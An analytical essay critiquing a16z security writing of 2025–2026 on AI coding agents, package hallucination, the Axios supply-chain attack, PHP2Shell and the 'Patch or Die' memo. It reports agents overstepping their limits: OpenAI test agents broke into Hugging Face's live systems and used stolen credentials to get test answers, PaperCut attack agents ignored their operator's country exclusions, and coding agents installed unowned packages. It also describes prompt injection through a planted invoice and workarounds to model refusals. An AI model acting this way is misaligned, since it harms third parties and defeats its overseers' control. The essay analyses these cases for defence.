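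Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the study with five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages named did not exist, and DeepSeek's open model did about as well as the commercial ones. Weaker models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found an average hallucination rate of 24.7% in Python. Giving the models retrieved package information cut the rate to 11.5%.

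Attackers have made little use of invented names so far. Of 2,282 names that the models in Churilov's study invented, 25 were registered within about six months, at least one of them with malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware in the past. But the attack is cheap. Churilov estimates that a search for invented names the size of his study costs about $1,160. Registration is free, and 104 of the invented names came from all five models. The low cost counts against de la Garza's hope in 2024 that tight budgets would hold attackers back.

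De la Garza and colleagues also mentioned a researcher whose dummy package was downloaded 30,000 times "in weeks", largely by AI-driven workflows. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison identifies the researcher as Bar Lanyado and gives the period as three months. A download count does not show who or what downloaded a package, and some downloads come from automated malware scanners. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* reports that when Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI during a test, one of the 15 outside systems that fetched it was a security company's scanner.

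Much better evidence appeared in August 2026, after the article. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report on an experiment by an Israeli start-up. The researchers examined 8,265 files in which defense contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms summarize their websites for AI systems. They found that 120 of the files referred to unregistered packages or web domains.

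The researchers registered a handful of the names and uploaded packages that only contacted their server and recorded which program had started each installation. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company had installed one. A few dozen more installations followed, some at other Fortune 500 companies. The records pointed to coding agents, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Ars Technica's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed unowned code inside corporate networks* (2026) adds that at least one site was already directing visitors to live malware.

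The agents in this experiment followed a real company's documentation and invented nothing, and a hurried developer might have done the same. The experiment had no human comparison group, and nobody counted the agents that read the same files and installed nothing. Still, it demonstrates what de la Garza and colleagues had only argued, that agents inside large companies install unknown code and nobody stops them.

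### Six minutes against 267 days

The article states that Socket, which it identifies as an a16z portfolio company, detected the malicious dependency within 6 minutes. It compares this with an industry average of 267 days to detect a supply chain breach, and describes Socket as "roughly 63,000 times faster".

The arithmetic is about right. There are 384,480 minutes in 267 days, and dividing by 6 gives 64,080. With Socket's exact time of 6 minutes and 29 seconds, the ratio is about 59,300.

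The comparison wrongly counts all 267 days as detection time. The figure matches IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, a study of 600 organisations that had suffered breaches. When a breach came through a vendor or the supply chain, they took an average of 196 days to identify it and another 71 to contain it. Using only the 196 days lowers the ratio to about 43,500. In IBM's 2026 report, the combined time is 258 days, according to Cycode.

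Even the corrected ratio compares two different things. IBM measures the time from when an intruder gets into a company to when the company notices, which may involve working out which supplier let the intruder in. Socket measured the time from when a file appeared on a public registry to when a scanner marked it as suspicious. The first bad Axios release came 15 minutes after that, so there was not yet a breach to discover. A company could use Socket and still take months to notice an intruder who got in another way.

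De la Garza and colleagues also wrote that XZ Utils "took two years to surface". Elsewhere in the article, they say the attacker spent two years winning the maintainer's trust, so this figure is not a detection time either.

A fairer comparison is with how quickly others caught the same attack. Users were reporting it about an hour after the malicious dependency appeared, and Desimone publicly warned of it after 107 minutes. Socket was therefore roughly 9 times faster than the first reports and 16 times faster than the warning. These ratios are far smaller than 63,000, but the lead was valuable because infections began within two minutes of the Axios release, and only a flag raised before then could have protected everyone.

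After Socket flagged the package, npm went on distributing it for more than three hours. A company that let Socket block flagged packages could have avoided the infection, but anyone else got no benefit until npm acted. Patch Day Alert's *Three hours was the good outcome* is therefore too dismissive in calling Socket's detection "the six-minute gap that didn't matter".

### Scanning, pinning and waiting

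Socket caught the package through behavioural analysis, which examines what a package's code would do instead of looking up its name. The scanner checks, for example, whether the code contacts the internet, runs system commands, reads stored secrets or disguises its own text. An encryption library has little reason to do most of these things. The malicious plain-crypto-js ran a script when installed, hid 18 pieces of text behind two layers of encoding, and downloaded a program from an unfamiliar server.

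Legitimate packages do some of these things too. Many run a script on installation, for instance to prepare code for the user's type of computer. Suppose a registry receives 100,000 new releases in a week, of which 300 are malicious. A scanner that catches all 300 but wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises 997 false alarms, so more than three quarters of its warnings are wrong. If the scanner blocks packages automatically, each false alarm can delay someone's work.

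Neither Socket's report on Axios nor *Et Tu, Agent?* gives a false-alarm rate, so the six minutes do not show how good the scanner is overall. Desimone's experience suggests that false alarms are common enough for experts to expect them. In *How we caught the Axios supply chain attack*, he recalls that when his own monitoring tool raised the alert, he first thought it "must be a false positive". He had built the tool in an afternoon, which suggests that detecting this attack did not require a large commercial product.

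Attackers adapt to scanners as well. StepSecurity explains the harmless first version of plain-crypto-js as a way to avoid alarms about brand-new packages.

Two free measures would have stopped the Axios attack for many companies, and de la Garza and colleagues mention neither. One is pinning, which means setting the installer to use an exact version. Many projects accept any compatible newer release, so a project built on Axios 1.14.0 could install the malicious 1.14.1 at its next installation. The other is delaying new releases. An installer set to reject anything less than a day old would have skipped both malicious releases, because npm removed them within about three hours. Huntress recommends both measures. They can also work when an agent does the installing, provided the company enforces them in the installer and the agent cannot change the settings.

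Pinning Trivy by its version label didn't protect companies from TeamPCP, because the attacker had changed the code behind the labels. Companies would have needed to pin the code's unique fingerprint. Pinning also doesn't help an agent choose a new package safely.

Waiting to install new releases works only if somebody else finds the malware in the meantime, so scanners such as Socket's and Desimone's are useful even to companies that don't run them. Waiting a day would do little against a patient attacker like the one behind the XZ backdoor. It would also delay urgent security fixes, which are themselves new releases, so a company needs a way to install those early.

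## July to October 2026: Agents as insiders and the call for emergency measures

De la Garza thinks chief information security officers (CISOs) no longer have the power to ban agents. In a16z's October 2025 podcast with Livingstone, he said the cloud had made "the no CISOs", those who refused new technology, "roadkill on the Internet". He said every CISO he spoke to now wanted to know how to permit AI safely. Livingstone said chief executives expect AI to supply next year's growth, so security teams can't ask for a delay as they could when the cloud was new. Employees are also adopting the tools without permission.

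Microsoft has taken this approach to the open-source agent OpenClaw. Its post *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) warns that OpenClaw has few built-in security controls and is spreading quickly in company trials, but offers guidance on running it and does not call for a ban. Yonatan Zunger, a deputy CISO at Microsoft, gives a practical reason in advice the company published, which is that employees look for ways around security controls when these make software too hard to use. De la Garza interviewed Zunger's colleague Aaron Zollman, Microsoft's deputy CISO for gaming, in August 2026.

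### Neo and the agent on the laptop

On July 20, 2026, a16z announced that it had led the first funding round of Neo, a start-up that controls what agents do on endpoints (laptops and other devices on which people run software). In *Investing in Neo*, Lackey and de la Garza (2026) divide endpoint security into three generations. Antivirus programs looked for known malicious files. Their successors, from companies such as CrowdStrike and SentinelOne, monitored how programs behaved. Both were designed on the assumption that a person starts a program and that the program might misbehave. An agent breaks this assumption because it acts on its own, with all the privileges of its user.

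Suppose an accountant asks an agent to summarize a folder of invoices, and one invoice contains hidden instructions to upload the payroll file. If the agent follows them, the security software finds no malware, because the attack uses none. It records only an approved program using the accountant's account to open a file the accountant may open. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) describes the same danger under an older name, the "confused deputy", which is a program with broad privileges that someone else manipulates into misusing them.

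Lackey and de la Garza say existing tools fail once they cannot tell whether a person or an agent acted. Tools have this problem with only some agents. Endpoint software usually records which program started which, so it can trace a command back to a coding agent that runs as a separate program. An agent that operates the accountant's own browser is harder to identify, because the websites it visits can detect only the accountant's signed-in session. A tool that identifies the agent must still determine whether the accountant wanted the upload.

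Lackey and de la Garza claim that "this is not a gap incumbents can patch." They expect most established vendors to add basic discovery of AI tools, but think anything more would require them to rebuild their products from scratch.

The vendors had already gone further. In 2025 Microsoft introduced Entra Agent ID, which gives an agent its own identity in a company's sign-in system, and CrowdStrike released AIDR, which monitors prompts and agents' actions. SentinelOne had bought one specialist firm, Prompt Security, and Palo Alto Networks had bought another, Koi. In *Securing and governing the rise of autonomous agents*, Sakhnov, Microsoft's deputy CISO for identity, expected that companies might have more agents than human users by 2026.

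None of this proves that the vendors' products work well. For example, an agent that an employee downloads and runs under their own login may never receive a separate identity. But Lackey and de la Garza offer no test in which Neo does better, and the vendors can buy what they fail to build. The claim also fits poorly with their 2025 essay, in which endpoint vendors absorbed one separate product after another. Two of Neo's three founders came from SentinelOne, so they know what its software can and cannot do. a16z could make money even if the claim is wrong, by selling Neo to an incumbent.

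### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, the agents broke out of the test and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack the company. Zhang and Colby (2026) write in *The New Security Agenda* that the agents exploited vulnerabilities and used stolen credentials to get the answers to their tests.

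De la Garza discussed this kind of behavior with the heads of Truffle Security and Socket, two companies he works with. In its notes to the episode, a16z warns that the easiest path for an autonomous system may also be the most dangerous one. When an agent meets an obstacle, the quickest way past it may be to use a leaked password.

In August he discussed the breach at Black Hat, a security conference, with Nick Warner and Max Pollard, the chief executives of Neo and Cotool. a16z (2026) summarized the lesson as the "awkward reality" that defenders have to ask models the same questions that attackers do. An engineer who finds a strange script on a server may need to know which flaw it targets and whether it would work on that machine. An attacker would ask the same thing, so a model trained to refuse attackers may also refuse the engineer. According to a16z, security teams were finding ways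 around such refusals.

An attack later that month suggests that refusals can leave defenders worse off than attackers. Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, describe how one person had a few hundred agents attack PaperCut, a print-management program used by schools and offices. The agents wrote working attacks for two flaws that had been public for four days and broke into their first victim in under four hours. The next morning they broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries. The attacker used a cheap open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, so the safeguards on the leading American models did not stop the attack.

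The safeguards may still stop less capable attackers, so model makers shouldn't necessarily drop them. They could instead verify security teams and give them a version that refuses fewer requests. In *The Dream of the 1990s Is Alive Again in Cybersecurity*, Lackey (2026) points to another option, specialized models trained for attack testing, and names Hinoki Security as a supplier.

### The PHP flaws

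On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws that researchers called PHP2Shell. The flaws were more than ten years old and allowed an attacker to run code on a web server without logging in. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*, reports that both had a severity rating of 9.2 out of 10 and that details had leaked before the planned announcement. Zhang and Colby write that researchers working through OpenAI's Patch the Planet program had helped find the flaws.

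Security agencies told organizations to install the fixes immediately or take their systems offline, as Kelly (2026) reported in *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*. Dozens of governments and businesses took websites down. De la Garza and Lackey sent their emergency advice to a16z's portfolio companies the next day.

Many attacks followed, but most failed. Amazon found that someone had tried to exploit the flaws on one of its decoy servers on October 17, four days before the fix. By October 26, a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Palo Alto Networks linked a break-in at a European government agency to the flaws but later withdrew the statement.

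Adel Karimi of Perplexity provided the first solid confirmation, recording 35 successful attacks on decoy servers that he had deliberately set up to favor the attacker. The security company Trail of Bits said it had a private exploit that worked on ordinary configurations. But Jake Knott of watchTowr was firm that attackers could not reliably hit servers at random.

Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*, cites a count by the company Censys that more than 10 million of 42 million PHP services on the internet had received the fix within a week. The fast response may have prevented a disaster, or the flaws may have been hard to exploit. On November 19, the PHP developers fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which resulted from an incomplete October fix, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*. In December, Irei (2026) asked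 in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

### "Patch or Die"

In *Patch or Die*, published on October 23, De la Garza and Lackey (2026) write that the previous week "should make it obvious that things have changed" and that attackers are exploiting flaws at an unprecedented rate. The PHP case is weak evidence for that, and the PaperCut campaign, which they don't mention, is much stronger. They ask company leaders to consider five "drastic changes".

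De la Garza and Lackey say the average enterprise spends about 10% of its technology budget on security, and suggest doubling that. They give no source for the 10% and don't explain why 20% would be the right amount. For a company that spends $50 million on technology, doubling security's share would add $5 million to security. Unless the total rises, the rest of the budget, which pays for the programmers and administrators who install most of the fixes, would have to shrink by 11%.

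a16z's own survey, which Zhang and Colby published five days later, suggests that budgets are at least moving in this direction. Of 100 CISOs at companies with more than 1,000 employees, 87% expected security spending to rise in 2027, mostly on tools. All seven of their most common priorities for 2027 involved AI. The survey is small, CISOs have an interest in larger budgets, and a16z invests in companies that sell to them. The 87% is also a count of those who expect any increase at all, so it says little about support for doubling.

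The memo tells companies to consider delaying new features and products until they have patched all vulnerabilities. Microsoft set a good precedent in the early 2000s, when it stopped work on Windows features for two months to concentrate on security. It later shipped an update that turned on the firewall by default.

A company that took the word "all" in the memo literally might not release anything for most of a year, since companies took an average of 252 days to fix a flaw in a Veracode report that Ezra and Zhang cite. Meanwhile, new flaws would keep appearing. APNIC's *The day after the zero-days* (2026) argues that the discovery of flaws now grows with spending on AI, while the capacity to install fixes does not. The advice also brings back some of the power to say no that de la Garza had declared dead a year earlier, although the memo gives it to company leaders and accuses some security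 teams of being too slow to adopt new technology.

**Switching off neglected systems** is the best of the five points. Nobody can break into a forgotten test server once it is off, and switching it off takes little effort. The PHP flaws also showed why companies need to know what they are running. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP at all.

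The memo's rule for choosing what to shut down is cruder: "If it isn't tied to revenue, kill it." Taken literally, the rule would eliminate backups and the test environments in which companies check that a patch won't break their website. It would also spare some of the worst systems because they earn money. In October attackers raised the temperature of refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets, mostly through controllers so old that they no longer receive fixes. Supermarkets can disconnect these controllers from the internet while keeping the refrigerators running.

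De la Garza and Lackey want zero tolerance to replace risk acceptance, the formal decision to leave a known security problem unfixed. A hospital might accept the risk of an old scanner, for instance, because replacing it would take a year. The two say that over ten years this process has become a way to justify never fixing anything.

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, prioritizes flaws by keeping a catalog of those that attackers are known to have exploited or tried to exploit, and it sets deadlines for federal agencies to fix them. It added the PHP flaws on Monday, October 26, and gave agencies until that Thursday to fix them.

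Ranking flaws helps because attackers use few of them. Ezra and Zhang cite an estimate that attackers have been seen exploiting only about 6% of published flaws. A company with 10,000 flaws, 600 of which attackers will eventually use, might have enough staff to fix 1,000 a month. Fixing them in random order would remove about 60 of the dangerous ones in the first month, while following a perfect ranking would remove all 600. No ranking is perfect, but companies are struggling to fix even the flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Ezra and Zhang report Verizon's finding that organizations had fully fixed only 26% of those flaws in its data.

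The memo's argument has some merit, however. The 6% figure comes from a time when writing an exploit took a skilled person weeks, and AI has made that much easier. CISA's catalog can also lag behind attacks. It listed the PHP flaws nine days after the first attempt Amazon saw, though the agency had already told everyone to patch by then.

Severity ratings can mislead too. *Defense in Depth, Rebuilt for Machine Speed* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes a flaw in Linux that the software company Red Hat had rated as moderate because an attacker would need very precise timing. An unreleased Anthropic model got the timing right in under an hour. A company that had accepted the risk because of that rating would have needed to reconsider.

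So companies have good reason to review old decisions and put an expiry date on new ones. The case for abolishing the process is weaker, because some flaws have no fix. About a quarter of the security advisories for industrial equipment in 2025 offered neither a patch nor another remedy. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, adds that some bugs depend on what the software is for and who should be allowed to do what, which an AI tool cannot learn from the code alone. He concludes that defenders will have to ration their effort. A hospital that keeps its old scanner accepts a risk with or without a form, but the form at least records who decided and why.

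### Can companies patch fast enough?

The title *Patch or Die* implies that faster patching is the answer. Two weeks later, Ezra and Zhang argued on the same a16z site that patching harder will not close the gap. Finding the affected systems, testing the fix, scheduling it and checking that it worked still takes weeks. Industrial controllers may get updates once a year, and medical devices can need new certification after a change. Rushing is also dangerous. In July 2024 a single faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

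They would rather protect such systems from outside. During the PHP emergency, hosting companies and content-delivery networks, which pass traffic between visitors and websites, could block attacks before they reached unpatched servers. Between 2.6 and 4.4 million PHP installations had no such protection, and most of those ran versions that will never get a patch.

These filters are mainly a temporary measure. CISA said they might provide some protection for a while, and Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes the PHP developer Gina Peter Banyard, who rejected a suggested change of settings and insisted that upgrading was the only remedy. Ezra and Zhang's own history also strongly supports patching. The WannaCry attack of 2017 disrupted 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts 59 days after Microsoft had released the fix.

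Lackey wrote about the subject again on November 16, this time without de la Garza. He expects companies to patch vastly faster, but admits that no one maintains much of their software anymore. Of the two approaches, only Ezra and Zhang's can work for that software. Both articles also serve a16z's interests as an investor. Lackey says the firm is excited about start-ups that speed up patching, and Ezra and Zhang promise "six generational opportunities" in their subtitle.

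### More agents, each an insider threat

The memo's last point is to "scale up agents not people". De la Garza and Lackey argue that attacks now move at machine speed, so companies should automate as much detection and response as they can. But they also warn that "every AI agent is an insider threat".

The two statements can both be true. Employees are also potential insider threats, but companies still hire them, limit their access and have someone check their work. The Hugging Face breach and the PaperCut campaign, in which agents ignored a list of 28 countries their operator had told them to avoid, are good reasons to treat agents the same way.

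Security agents are particularly difficult to secure because they need a lot of power to be useful. An agent that installs patches must be able to change live systems. An agent that investigates break-ins reads files and messages that an attacker may have written, which exposes it to prompt injection. If it can also disconnect machines, an attacker might trick it into shutting down the company's own website. The memo mentions none of this, and it doesn't recommend restricting each agent to its task, though de la Garza had spent much of the Keycard conversation on that idea. It also doesn't specify which actions should require a person's approval.

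Only 4% of the CISOs in a16z's survey expected to cut security staff in 2027. Nearly half expected to employ more, and about half expected no change. Zhang and Colby explain that companies want to use AI to do more security work, such as investigating alerts that would otherwise wait. Companies would then have both more agents and more people to supervise those agents, which is safer than what the memo recommends.
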